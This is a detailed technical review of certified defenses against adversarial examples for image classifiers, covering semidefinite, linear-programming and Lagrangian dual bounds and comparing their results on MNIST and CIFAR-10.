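Raghunathan and colleagues trained five networks, each with one fully connected hidden layer of 500 units, using a different objective for each. The first had no protection, the second penalized the Frobenius norm of the weights, and the third penalized their spectral norm. The fourth used adversarial training against a 40-step PGD attack, and the fifth used the SDP penalty. They tuned all the settings for low error under PGD at ε = 0.1, then computed the SDP, spectral and Frobenius bounds for each network.

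The SDP bound was the tightest of the three on every network, but it was of little use on most of them. It came fairly close to the PGD error on the network with the Frobenius penalty, but that network was easy to attack anyway. The adversarially trained network had an error of only about 11% under PGD, but its SDP bound was far higher. Only the network trained with the SDP penalty was provably robust. Its error was 4.2% on clean images and 15% or 16% under PGD (the paper gives both figures), and the certificate guarantees that no attack within ε = 0.1 can raise it above 35%. The two networks with norm penalties had errors above 35% under PGD alone.

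Tjeng and colleagues ran their exact solver on this network with a limit of 20 minutes per image and placed the true error between 14.36% and 30.81%. The solver struggled because most hidden units can switch phase inside the ball. The SDP penalty does not discourage this, because its bound treats every unit as free to switch, so fixing a unit's phase does not lower the penalty. The solver ran out of time on 372 images that the SDP certificate had already proved robust, so the two methods together leave about 27% unproved. A later and tighter Stanford relaxation left only 20% of a sample of 1,000 images uncertified, so most of the gap between 15% and 35% was looseness in the bound.

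### Is it safer to minimize an upper bound?

Raghunathan and colleagues argue that training on an upper bound on the worst-case loss has an advantage besides the certificate. Any estimate of this loss that takes little compute is less accurate for some weights than for others. Minimizing a lower bound favors weights for which the estimate is much too low, so the network looks robust only because the attack fails on it. With an upper bound, a loose estimate makes the objective too high, so the optimizer tends to avoid those weights.

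Training against FGSM fails in this way. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, describe catastrophic overfitting, in which a network still resists the one-step attack but its accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero. They prevented this by mixing an upper bound from interval arithmetic into the loss. Adding strong noise to the one-step attack also prevents it at smaller radii.

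The argument is much weaker when the attack is stronger. Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact worst-case error of a PGD-trained MNIST network with two hidden layers of 200 units. It was 9.74% at ε = 0.1, and PGD had found 9.03%, so training had not exploited PGD's weaknesses much. The SDP-trained network has a similar clean error but a true worst-case error of at least 14.36%. The architectures differ, but on this evidence the PGD-trained network is more robust, even though it was trained on a lower bound.

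Minimizing an upper bound also steers the optimizer away from some good networks, because the bound is loose at their weights. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, reports that adversarially trained networks still have clearly better clean accuracy and resistance to attacks than certified ones, and that the best certified training now combines an attack with an upper bound. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes such a mixture as "unsound but favourable". The mixed loss guarantees nothing by itself, but a sound verifier can supply the proof after training. The upper bound alone sometimes works better than an attack. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, De Palma and colleagues found that training on interval bounds alone could beat training against a ten-step PGD attack when the radius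 was large. Minimizing an upper bound protects against being fooled by a weak attack and makes a proof possible, but it doesn't reliably give the more robust network.

### Where the certificate stops working

The certificate takes little computation because it uses one number for all inputs, but this is also the main reason it is loose. At the point (−5, 0) in the small network, both units are off throughout the ball and the margin is 2.5 everywhere, which is exactly what the triangle relaxation gives. The SDP still subtracts 2.41 because the margin changes quickly elsewhere in the input space. The SDP was tighter at the origin, so neither bound is always better. In their later paper, Raghunathan and colleagues note that an ordinary network may have small gradients near real images and large ones elsewhere, and a uniform bound cannot take advantage of this.

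The certificate is limited to one hidden layer because, with a second, the gradient contains products of the two layers' derivatives and the objective is no longer quadratic. Wang and colleagues found a different program that handles deeper networks, but its bound on the gradient norm of an eight-layer network was 8,327, while the largest value among 200,000 random inputs was 1,131.

The size of P is a further obstacle. Raghunathan and colleagues used only fully connected networks, for which P already has 1,285 rows and columns. Each additional hidden unit adds a row and a column, and the small convolutional network that Wong and Kolter's bound could handle has 4,804 hidden units.

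## Why several certified defenses appeared within months of each other

The Stanford semidefinite certificate and the Carnegie Mellon linear-programming bound became public within a week of each other in the autumn of 2017. Two groups had already published other kinds of guarantee that year, and several more followed in 2018. The papers give part of the explanation, which is that earlier defenses kept failing and exact solvers were too slow to train with. The other likely causes are inferred.

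### The order of the papers

The semidefinite paper by Raghunathan and colleagues became public shortly before Wong and Kolter's, although its preprint appeared almost three months later. Raghunathan and colleagues submitted it to the *6th International Conference on Learning Representations* (ICLR) by the deadline of 27 October 2017, and ICLR hosted submissions anonymously on a public website. They posted the preprint on 29 January 2018, the day ICLR announced its decisions. Wong and Kolter posted their first version on 2 November 2017 and cited the semidefinite paper as an anonymous work released a few days earlier. Raghunathan and colleagues also say that theirs came first.

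Each group calls the other's work concurrent, and the dates, six days apart, support this. That is very little time to derive a bound, program it and train networks on it, and Wong and Kolter's first version already reported a convolutional MNIST network with a certified error below 8.4% at ε = 0.1. They had reduced this to 5.82% by the final version of June 2018.

### Two guarantees of a different kind

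The earliest guarantee of 2017 in this line came from Saarland University in Germany, in May. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, asked how far an attacker must move an input to change the predicted class. Their argument integrates the gradient along the path of the perturbation, as the Stanford certificate does, but it bounds the gradient only near the input in question. Let f(x) be the margin over one rival and G(R) the largest size of the margin's gradient within distance R of x. A perturbation smaller than both R and f(x)/G(R) cannot use up the margin. Choosing the best R gives the guaranteed radius

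max over R of min{ f(x)/G(R), R }.

With several rivals, the smallest ratio f/G counts.

The small network from earlier sections, with margin 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows the advantage of a local bound. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the gradient is measured by its ℓ1 norm. At the point (−5, 0), no perturbation up to 2.5 can switch either unit on, so G(R) is 0 up to R = 2.5 and 2 beyond it. The guaranteed radius is therefore 2.5. Using the largest gradient anywhere in the input space would give only 2.5/2 = 1.25. The smallest perturbation that reduces the margin to zero has size 3.75.

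Hein and Andriushchenko tested the idea on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with networks of 1,024 smooth hidden units. The local guarantees were up to eight times larger than global ones. They also trained networks with a penalty on the differences between the gradients of the class scores. The penalty is only a proxy for the guarantee, because it measures gradients at the training images and not throughout the balls around them. Even so, training with it increased the local guarantee relative to the global one. On MNIST, the global guarantee averaged 69% of the local one for a network trained without any penalty, and 21% for the network trained with this one.

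"Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation" (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) presents its result as the first guarantee for individual inputs. Reluplex could already prove robustness around a single input by searching, but the new method used a formula. The formula covers networks with one hidden layer, and the experiments measure perturbations by Euclidean distance. The computation grows rapidly for deeper networks because it has to follow almost every path through the network separately. A Euclidean guarantee also doesn't transfer easily to the ℓ∞ setting. The corners of an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 around an MNIST image are 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 away in Euclidean distance, so a Euclidean guarantee needs a radius of at least 2.8 to cover the ball.

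In October, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, took another route at Stanford. They replaced the attacker's fixed limit with a price. Moving an example from z₀ to z typically costs γ times the squared distance, so the attacker maximizes

loss(z) − γ‖z − z₀‖².

If the slope of the loss changes gradually and γ is large enough, subtracting the parabola leaves a function with a single peak. Gradient ascent then finds the actual worst case without a relaxation. This fails for ReLU networks because their slope changes abruptly, so Sinha and colleagues used a smooth activation function instead. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as normal.

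Their certificate bounds the average loss and does not prove that any particular image is safe. The attacker may shift the whole data distribution, changing some examples more than others, as long as the average squared distance is at most ρ. The expected loss is then at most γρ, plus the average of the maximum above, plus a statistical term for the finite sample. Sinha and colleagues concede that the statistical term may make the bound too large for security-critical uses, and they omit it when they plot the certificate. The bound holds without it for a fixed test set. The guarantee is also limited to small perturbations. On MNIST, their chosen γ gave a single peak for 98% of the training images, but protecting against larger perturbations requires a smaller γ. The method then becomes a heuristic like other adversarial training, and in their tests it did worse than its competitors against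 large attacks.

### Why the groups wanted proofs

Most of the researchers give the failure of earlier defenses as a reason for their work. Raghunathan and colleagues describe an arms race in which stronger attacks soon defeat each new defense, and ask how to end it. One of their examples is from 2017, when Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated essentially all known methods for detecting adversarial examples. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that none of the countermeasures proposed by then came with a guarantee.

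In February 2018, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke most of the unproved defenses that ICLR had just accepted. This is the best-known demonstration that such defenses can fail, but it came too late to explain the papers of 2017. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, a DeepMind paper from March 2018 by Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, cites it as evidence that testing against weak attacks leads to wrong conclusions about robustness.

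A second influence was probably the work of Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT, who in June 2017 had presented defense as robust optimization, which means minimizing the worst-case loss. Madry's group approximated that loss from below with PGD, the Carnegie Mellon and Stanford certificates bounded it from above, and Sinha and colleagues replaced it with a problem they could solve. Wong and Kolter call their training method a robust optimization procedure, and Sinha and colleagues present Madry's objective as a constrained version of their own. But the claim that Madry's paper prompted the others is an inference, because robust optimization was already an established field and Hein and Andriushchenko had published a month before Madry's group.

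### Why they did not train with exact solvers

Raghunathan and colleagues object that exact solvers can take exponential time, and that using them in training "would require a separate search for each gradient step". Each step changes the weights, so a proof about the old network may not hold for the new one. Sinha and colleagues call the computation prohibitive even on small networks. The DeepMind researchers add that exact solvers rely heavily on the network being piecewise linear, which excludes smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid.

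The available results gave the research groups little reason for optimism. In 2017, Carlini and colleagues had used formal verification to find exact worst cases for ten inputs to a network of 72 units. They told the Stanford group that the network misclassified four of the ten before any attack and six at ε = 0.05. Wong and Kolter believed the convolutional network they certified in November was the largest anyone had verified.

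Reluplex-type solvers were slow, and their output was also hard to use for training. As Raghunathan and colleagues describe it, such a solver answers yes or no to whether an adversarial example exists within ε. That answer has no useful gradient. A relaxation gives a number that changes gradually with the weights, so training can improve it even while it is still too low to prove robustness.

The new bounds suited software that machine-learning groups already used, such as TensorFlow, which computes gradients automatically for any formula built from standard operations. Wong and Kolter's bound consists of such operations, and Raghunathan and colleagues needed only one custom operation, for the largest eigenvalue. Automatic differentiation seems to have helped several groups reach the same idea at once, though this is an inference from how they built their methods. The ICLR deadline probably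 also explains some of the timing, at least for the Stanford certificate.

### Two networks and two bounds

The January 2018 version of the semidefinite paper directly compares the two methods. Wong and Kolter trained a network on their bound, using the Stanford architecture with one hidden layer of 500 units, and gave it to Raghunathan and colleagues. The Stanford group then applied both bounds to both networks on MNIST at ε = 0.1.

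| Network | PGD error | Certified error, semidefinite bound | Certified error, linear-programming bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Trained on the linear-programming bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each bound is almost useless on the network trained for the other, although both networks resist PGD fairly well. Much of this failure comes from looseness in the bounds. On the first network, the semidefinite bound proves that the worst-case error is at most 35%, but the linear-programming bound leaves 99% of the test images uncertified, so it misses at least 64% that are robust. On the second network, the linear-programming bound leaves 26% uncertified and the semidefinite bound leaves 93%, so the semidefinite bound misses at least 67% that are robust. Each network's own bound misses far fewer robust images, at most 20% of the test set for the first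 network and 4% for the second.

Certified error therefore measures how well a network fits the bound as well as how robust it is, so it is a poor way to rank networks trained for different bounds. The second network looks far more robust under the linear-programming bound, with a certified error of 26% compared with 99% for the first, but the semidefinite bound reverses the order. On the best evidence for each, the true error is between 15% and 35% for the first network and between 22% and 26% for the second, so either could be more robust.

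The small network can reproduce both failures. At the origin, only the semidefinite bound proved it robust. If the output weights of both hidden units are doubled, only the triangle relaxation succeeds at (−5, 0), because the semidefinite bound subtracts 2(1 + √2) ≈ 4.83 from a margin of 2.5. Training on the linear-programming bound encourages units to keep their phase near the training images but does little to limit gradients far away, while training on the semidefinite bound limits gradients everywhere but does not discourage units from switching phase.

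Wong and Kolter's shortcut of fixing α explains little of the mismatch, because the full linear program failed on nearly as many images when Raghunathan and colleagues later ran it on the semidefinite-trained network.

A guarantee of at most 26% error under one bound remains valid however badly another bound performs. Raghunathan and colleagues defend training for provability by comparing networks with software. No method can decide every interesting property of every program, but programmers can write programs that are easy to verify. But neither bound helps someone who already has a network and wants to know whether it is robust. Raghunathan and colleagues consider the two bounds complementary and suggest combining them.

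### The groups that followed

Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues published their Fast-Lin bounds in April 2018. The bounds enclose each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines, the same choice Wong and Kolter had made by fixing α.

Researchers at ETH Zurich came to certified training from program analysis, where *abstract interpretation* is an established technique. It follows a set of possible values through a program instead of running the program on one input at a time. In *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2020) recount that it could verify much larger networks than Reluplex could, and that with these larger networks it became clear how much provable training could add. In 2018 the group built DiffAI, which made the analysis differentiable. DiffAI can describe a set as a box, which amounts to interval arithmetic, or as a hybrid zonotope, which also records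 some of the dependencies between units but takes more computation. Mirman and colleagues write that the first attempts at provable training handled at most two convolutional layers, while the next round, including DiffAI, handled networks of up to 230,000 units.

DeepMind's first contribution verified networks without changing them. Dvijotham and colleagues describe the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon methods as having a different goal, which was to train networks that are easy to verify. They wanted to verify more kinds of network and more kinds of property. They noted that their bound was also differentiable in the weights and could be used for training, but left that for later work.

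## DeepMind's dual bound for general activations and constraints

The first Stanford certificate works only for networks with one hidden layer, and Wong and Kolter's formula works only for ReLU networks. In March 2018, Dvijotham and colleagues at DeepMind published a bound for feedforward networks of any depth with almost any activation function. It applies regardless of how the network was trained, but it requires a separate optimization for every image and rival class. On ReLU networks, it is at best as tight as the triangle relaxation's linear program.

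### The general problem

The method searches for the largest violation of a property, which requires a linear function of the network's outputs to be at most zero for every input in a set S. For robustness, this function is r − s, the rival class's score minus the true class's score, so a negative maximum certifies robustness. A property with several linear conditions requires one optimization per condition.

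S can be any bounded set over which a linear function is easy to maximize. An ℓ∞ ball qualifies because the maximum puts each coordinate at one end of its range. The set need not be convex. For example, an attacker may be allowed to change at most k pixels, each by at most ε. The strongest attack on a linear function then changes the k pixels whose coefficients are largest in absolute value, which can be found by sorting. DeepMind also used this generality for two tasks outside image classification, one with GitHub data and one with sums of digits.

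### The Lagrangian relaxation

Each hidden layer k computes its values in two steps,

aₖ = Wₖzₖ₋₁ + bₖ and zₖ = h(aₖ),

where z₀ is the perturbed input x′ and h is the activation function. Folding the output layer's weights into a vector c and a constant d, one can write the violation as c·z_K + d, where K is the last hidden layer.

The relaxation stops enforcing these equations. Instead, it multiplies the error in each equation by a multiplier, μ for the first kind and λ for the second, and adds the products to the objective:

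c·z_K + d + Σ μₖ·(aₖ − Wₖzₖ₋₁ − bₖ) + Σ λₖ·(zₖ − h(aₖ)).

The maximization now runs over all values of the a's and z's within their lower and upper limits, and over all x′ in S, whether or not these values satisfy the network's equations. By weak duality, the new maximum is at least as large as the true one. This holds for any μ and λ, positive or negative, because the constraints are equations, so the added terms are zero at the values the network computes.

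No term of the new objective contains two different variables, so the problem splits into small independent ones:

- For the input a of each hidden unit, maximize μa − λh(a) between the limits ℓ and u.
- For the output z of each hidden unit, maximize a linear function over an interval, which means choosing one of its ends.
- For x′, maximize a linear function over S.

In the last hidden layer, Dvijotham and colleagues set λ to −c, which removes z_K from the objective.

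For an unstable ReLU, μa − λ max(a, 0) consists of two straight pieces that meet at a = 0. It is largest at ℓ, at 0 or at u, so its maximum is

max{ μℓ, 0, (μ − λ)u }.

In the small network from earlier sections, the task is to bound z₁ + z₂, whose true maximum is 2. The network has only one hidden layer, so both λ's are −1 and only the two μ's are free. If both μ's are −m, with m at least zero, each unit contributes max{2m, 0, 2 − 2m} and the input contributes 2m. With m = 0 the bound is 4, the same as from interval arithmetic. With m = 0.25 it is 3.5, and with m = 0.5 it is 3, the optimum of the linear program. With m = 1 it is 6, which is much looser but still valid.

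### Sigmoids and other activations

The sigmoid σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The function μa − λσ(a) is largest either at one of the limits or at a point between them where its slope is zero. A zero slope requires μ = λσ(a)(1 − σ(a)). Because σ(1 − σ) is never more than 1/4, this has a solution only if μ/λ is positive and at most 1/4. Solving the quadratic equation gives

σ(a) = (1 ± √(1 − 4μ/λ))/2,

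and inverting the sigmoid turns these two values into two candidates for a. The maximum is the largest value among these candidates, if they lie within the limits, and the two limits themselves. (The paper's final formula leaves out the inversion. A program that followed it literally could miss the maximum and produce an invalid bound.)

With sigmoids in place of the two ReLUs in the small network, interval arithmetic bounds the sum of the two units by 1.76. For the dual bound with m = 0.1966, the candidates are −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the largest value is 0.5345, at a = 1. The dual bound is therefore 2 × 0.5345 + 2 × 0.1966 = 1.462. It is exact, because the network reaches this value at x = (1, 0), where both units have an input of 1.

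Tanh and max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several values, have similar solutions. For any other increasing activation function, one can cut the interval into short pieces and bound μa and −λh(a) separately on each piece. This slightly overestimates the maximum, so the bound remains sound.

### Why the search can stop at any time

For fixed values of the a's, z's and x′, the objective is linear in the multipliers. The bound is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex in the multipliers. The multipliers can take any real values, so finding the best bound is an unconstrained convex problem, in which any local minimum is also a global minimum.

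Dvijotham and colleagues solve the dual problem with a subgradient method, a version of gradient descent for functions with kinks. The subgradient for each multiplier is the error in its equation at the current maximizing values. In the ReLU example with m = 0, the maximizing input to both units is 2, while x = (0, 0) would give them 0, so the error is 2. The method therefore lowers both μ's, which raises m and tightens the bound. Each step mainly involves multiplying by the network's weight matrices, as in an ordinary forward and backward pass.

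Every step yields a valid bound, so the search can stop when time runs out or as soon as the bound falls below zero, which proves the property. Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, point out that most standard linear-programming methods give a valid bound only once they reach the optimum, and that the dual simplex method, which can stop earlier, takes very slow steps. When they stopped the commercial solver Gurobi early, its bounds became much worse and the running time fell comparatively little.

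The ability to stop early also helps tighten the limits ℓ and u. Interval arithmetic provides initial limits. One can then optimize the dual for a few steps on each hidden unit, as if that unit were the output, and use the tighter limits in the final problem.

### Why the bound is no tighter for ReLU networks

For ReLU networks with the same ℓ and u, the best dual bound equals the optimum of Ehlers's linear program (Theorem 2 of the paper). It is no tighter even though DeepMind's derivation starts from the exact problem and never introduces a triangle.

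The closed form for the ReLU shows why. The expression μa − λz is linear in (a, z). On the graph of an unstable ReLU, it is largest at (ℓ, 0), (0, 0) or (u, u), which are the corners of the triangle. A linear function on a triangle also reaches its maximum at a corner. Once the problem has split into single units, maximizing over the whole triangle therefore gives the same value as maximizing over the ReLU's graph.

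The same reasoning applies to other activations if the triangle is replaced with the tightest convex set around the activation's graph. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proved this for sigmoid, tanh, max-pooling over separate groups of units, and several others. For a sigmoid, the curve itself forms part of the convex set's edge. The bound in the sigmoid example was exact because the worst case lies on that part.

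Theorem 2 concerns the best possible multipliers, and a search that stops early may end far from them. Bunel and colleagues at Oxford and DeepMind later derived a different dual with the same optimum. It keeps each activation together with the linear layer after it, so it needs only the μ's. They proved that for any μ, their bound is at least as tight as the 2018 bound with the same μ and any λ. Their dual also gave consistently better bounds in the same computing time on a convolutional CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD attacks.

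### The difference from Wong and Kolter's dual

The multipliers in the linear program's own dual must satisfy constraints. Wong and Kolter's backward pass satisfies them automatically and leaves only the α's free. In the small ReLU network, the backward pass computes ν₂ = (0.5, 0.5), which contains the best multipliers up to a change of sign. DeepMind's method would have to search for these multipliers.

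The formula is less suited to finding the best bound in a deep network, because the ν's near the input contain products of α's from several layers, which makes optimizing the α's a nonconvex problem. Wong and Kolter avoid this problem by fixing the α's. DeepMind's multipliers don't depend on one another, so the search for the best bound is convex and can approach the linear program's optimum, but it takes many passes through the network.

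A looser bound that can be computed in one pass is much more practical for training. In *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) say that searching for the multipliers takes too much computation to do during training, so they have a second network predict them.

Wong and colleagues wrote that DeepMind's method handles general activations but only feedforward networks without skip connections, which carry values past one or more layers. This is true of the layered form DeepMind presented, but the follow-up paper notes that suitable weights and activations can express skip connections in the same form.

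### Two guarantees for small perturbations

Theorem 2 does not show how far the linear program's optimum is from the true maximum. Dvijotham and colleagues proved two results about computing that maximum for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation, when perturbations are at most ε in Euclidean distance.

The first result is that the problem is easy when ε is small enough. Let g be the length of the violation's gradient at the original input, and let L be an upper bound on how fast the gradient can change. The activation's derivative must not change abruptly, which excludes the ReLU. If ε is below g/(2L), a simple procedure converges to the worst perturbation. Each step computes the gradient at the current point, then moves a distance ε from the original input in that direction. When ε is half the limit, the error bound shrinks by a factor of three with each step. This procedure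 is a gradient attack, which normally cannot prove robustness, but here it finds the true maximum because the gradient changes too little within such a small ball to create any other local maximum.

The second result allows a larger ε but is only approximate. It replaces each activation function with a quadratic that matches its value, slope and curvature at the original input. A quadratic function can be maximized exactly and efficiently over a Euclidean ball. If the activation's third derivative is bounded, the resulting maximum differs from the true one by at most κε³, where κ depends only on the weights and the activation, so adding κε³ gives a sound upper bound. At large ε, this error term may be too big for the bound to be useful.

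Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are strong and rarely hold in practice. Neither result covers their own image experiments, which use ℓ∞ balls. The group's later paper, *Efficient Neural Network Verification with Exactness Characterization*, gives conditions under which a semidefinite relaxation verifies deep ReLU networks exactly. Roughly, the worst input must lie well inside a region where the network is linear.

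### Results on images

Since Theorem 2 had settled the ReLU case, the main experiments used sigmoid and tanh networks trained on MNIST. Each combination of image and rival class got 300 seconds of computing time. A gradient-based attack provided lower bounds on the worst-case error.

The dual bound nearly matched the attack for perturbations of up to about 2 units on the 255-unit pixel brightness scale (ε = 0.008). At such small radii, the input to each hidden unit probably varies little, and a smooth activation is almost straight over a short interval. The thickness of the convex set around the activation shrinks with the square of the interval's length, which may explain why the bounds were so close.

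DeepMind also ran the first Stanford certificate, which gave a useful bound only for the smallest network, with 20 hidden units. This is partly because the certificate doesn't apply to networks with several hidden layers, and DeepMind plotted it as proving nothing for them.

For CIFAR-10, Dvijotham and colleagues report what they believe were the first non-trivial certified bounds. This can only refer to ℓ∞ perturbations, since Hein and Andriushchenko had already computed Euclidean guarantees on that dataset. In *A Dual Approach to Verify and Train Deep Networks* (2019), Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues describe the network as adversarially trained, with two hidden layers of 200 ReLUs, and concede that its quality was "rather poor". Because these are ReLUs, solving the linear program to optimality with the same limits would have given bounds at least as good, so the new result didn't come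 from a tighter relaxation.

Networks trained for certification did much better at larger radii. The Carnegie Mellon and Stanford groups had certified most MNIST test images at ε = 0.1 (about 26 pixel units), which is about 13 times the radius up to which DeepMind's bounds were nearly tight. The difference comes mainly from the networks. If DeepMind's method ran to convergence on Wong and Kolter's network with the same ℓ and u, its bound would be at least as tight as theirs.

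Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge these better results but reply that their method gives fairly tight bounds for any network, however it was trained. That claim is too strong. By Theorem 2, the 2018 dual cannot do better than the linear program with the same limits on the hidden units. The linear program had certified no images on Raghunathan and colleagues' PGD-trained MNIST network, and a later DeepMind run of it on the same network certified only 22%, although the error under PGD was 9%.

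## Two attempts to make certified training affordable

Training on Wong and Kolter's bound took too much time and memory for all but small networks. In May 2018 the Carnegie Mellon and DeepMind groups each published a more efficient way to train on a dual bound. Wong and colleagues, two of them from the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, kept the original formula and estimated its slowest terms with random projections. Dvijotham and colleagues trained a second network, the learned verifier, to supply the dual variables. DeepMind soon outperformed both with an even more efficient method, but the two earlier methods show why certified training took so much time and memory, and how much of that was avoidable.

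### A dual for each layer

Wong and Kolter had derived their backward pass for a plain stack of layers, without the skip connections of modern image networks such as ResNets. Wong and colleagues let each layer take input from any earlier layer and derived a "dual layer" for each type of operation. A dual layer consists of a rule for passing the vector ν backward and a term to add to the bound.

For linear and ReLU layers, the rules are the same as in the original formula. A skip connection becomes one in the opposite direction, so the ν's from the two routes are summed where the connection leaves the main path. Software can therefore assemble the bound for a new architecture automatically, much as it does gradients.

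The same scheme covers other activations because it needs only an upper bound on a small maximization for each operation. DeepMind's March paper had already solved that problem for the sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling. Batch normalization, which rescales and shifts a layer's values, is a linear layer after training. But it tends to center the values near zero, where ReLUs are unstable, and Wong and colleagues found that it made the bound worse.

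### Estimating a norm without its entries

The slowest terms to compute in the original formula are the norm ‖ν̂₁‖₁ and the sum of ℓⱼ max(νⱼ, 0) over unstable units, because both depend on the individual entries of a vector. In the worst case, the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of hidden units.

Wong and colleagues estimate the norm using the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails. If R₁, …, R_d are independent standard Cauchy numbers, the sum

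ν₁R₁ + … + ν_dR_d

has the same distribution as ‖ν‖₁ times a single standard Cauchy number. Half of all standard Cauchy numbers have an absolute value below 1, so the median absolute value of the sum is exactly ‖ν‖₁. The estimator draws r random vectors, computes the sum for each, and takes the median of the r absolute values. An average would not work, because the heavy tails make its expected value infinite.

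The sum can be computed without knowing the entries of ν. The backward pass is linear, so pushing one random vector forward through the network gives the sums for all the units in a layer at once. For MNIST, r random vectors replace the 784 vectors that the exact norm requires, one per pixel. The other slow term reduces to the same problem, because for negative ℓ

ℓ max(ν, 0) = ½(ℓν − |ℓν|).

Adding up the ℓν's takes one extra vector, and adding up the |ℓν|'s is another norm to estimate.

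With r fixed, the amount of computation grows linearly with the size of the network. In a test on a single convolutional layer, the exact computation ran out of memory at about 50,000 hidden units, while the estimator handled 4.2 million in under a second. For the small MNIST network, ten random vectors were enough to reach a test error comparable to that of exact training. An epoch then took less than a minute and used less than 700 MB of memory.

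### Are the reported certificates exact?

The median estimate is too low about half the time. An underestimated norm makes the margin look safer than it is, so a bound computed this way is not a proof. This does little harm in training, where a useful gradient is enough, but it matters for the certified error.

Wong and colleagues do not make it entirely clear whether they report exact bounds or estimates from random projections. They note that the exact bound is available at test time, when there are no gradients to store, but they also write that all results use 50 random projections unless otherwise noted, without saying whether this applies only to training. Exact bounds are more likely, because they describe the reported errors as upper bounds under any attack, and their code repository, Wong and Kolter's *Provably robust neural networks* (2017), includes a function for exact evaluation.

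They also derive a version that holds with high probability, using geometric means instead of medians. For the small MNIST network, being 99% sure that all 6,572 estimates are large enough requires estimating each quantity ten times, with 200 random vectors each time, and raising the largest of the ten estimates by 28%. This takes 2,000 random vectors, compared with 784 for the exact norm, so this version could save work only with much larger inputs or networks.

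### Cascades

Robust training penalizes large weights through the term ε‖ν̂₁‖₁, and Wong and colleagues found that many filters ended up as all zeros, leaving much of the network unused. Bigger networks don't fix this, so they built a cascade by training one network, removing the training examples it certifies, training a second network on the rest, and repeating. At test time the cascade gives the answer of the first network that can certify its own prediction.

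The table gives their errors in percent.

| Dataset | ε | Network | Certified, single | Clean, single | Certified, cascade | Clean, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | small, exact training | 4.48 | 1.26 | – | – |
| MNIST | 0.1 | small | 4.99 | 1.37 | 3.13 | 3.13 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | large | 3.67 | 1.08 | 3.42 | 3.18 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | small | 43.10 | 14.87 | 33.64 | 33.64 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | large | 45.66 | 12.61 | 41.62 | 35.24 |
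| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | small | 52.75 | 38.91 | 39.35 | 39.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | large | 46.59 | 31.28 | 38.84 | 36.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | ResNet | 46.11 | 31.72 | 36.41 | 35.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | small | 79.25 | 72.24 | 71.71 | 71.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | large | 83.43 | 80.56 | 79.24 | 79.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | ResNet | 78.22 | 71.33 | 70.95 | 70.77 |

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the certified error of 46% was a large improvement on the previous best, DeepMind's 80%. On MNIST, exact training of the same small network used in 2017 reduced the error from 5.82% to 4.48%, so part of the progress on MNIST must come from better training settings rather than scaling.

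Increasing network size helped less than one might expect. At ε = 8/255, the CIFAR-10 ResNet's certified error is only one percentage point lower than the small network's, although the ResNet has 107,496 hidden units, 17 times as many. The large network did worse than the small one at both larger radii.

The cascade figures need more caution than the single-network figures, because a cascade can change its answer within ε of an input it has certified. Suppose that inputs are single numbers and ε = 1. The first network answers A below 1.5 and B above, and the second always answers B. At 0, the first network certifies A. If an attacker moves the input to 1, the first network can no longer certify its answer because the boundary at 1.5 is within range, and the second certifies B. Training doesn't discourage this, since later networks aren't trained on the examples that earlier ones certified.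 Each network's certificate is valid for that network, but the cascade's certified error, unlike a single network's, is not an upper bound on its error under attack.

### A network that proposes the proof

The DeepMind dual from March 2018 has free multipliers, and finding good ones takes a separate search for every image. Dvijotham and colleagues reasoned that these searches have much in common, so a network could learn to predict their results. They call the classifier the "predictor" and train a second network, the "verifier", to output the multipliers from the label and the predictor's activations. The training loss is a weighted combination of the ordinary classification loss and a term that grows with the dual bound on the worst violation. Each gradient step adjusts the verifier to tighten the bound and the predictor to make the bound easier to satisfy.

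The verifier's multipliers don't have to be exact, because they only multiply errors that are zero in the real network. A poor prediction therefore loosens the bound but cannot make it false. In the small network from earlier sections, the true maximum of z₁ + z₂ is 2, and the best multipliers, both −0.5, give a bound of 3. If the verifier outputs −0.4 for both, the bound is 3.2. If it gets the sign wrong and outputs 1, the bound of 10 is still valid but too loose to be useful.

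Dvijotham and colleagues argue that using a network to predict the dual variables would not work with Wong and Kolter's dual, because an approximate prediction would violate its constraints. That is true if the network predicts all the dual variables, but it could predict the α's alone.

They trained convolutional networks similar to Wong and Kolter's small one and obtained these errors:

| Dataset | ε | Clean error | PGD error | Certified error |
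|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.20% | 2.87% | 4.44% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 16.59% | 33.14% | 37.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 51.36% | 67.28% | 73.33% |

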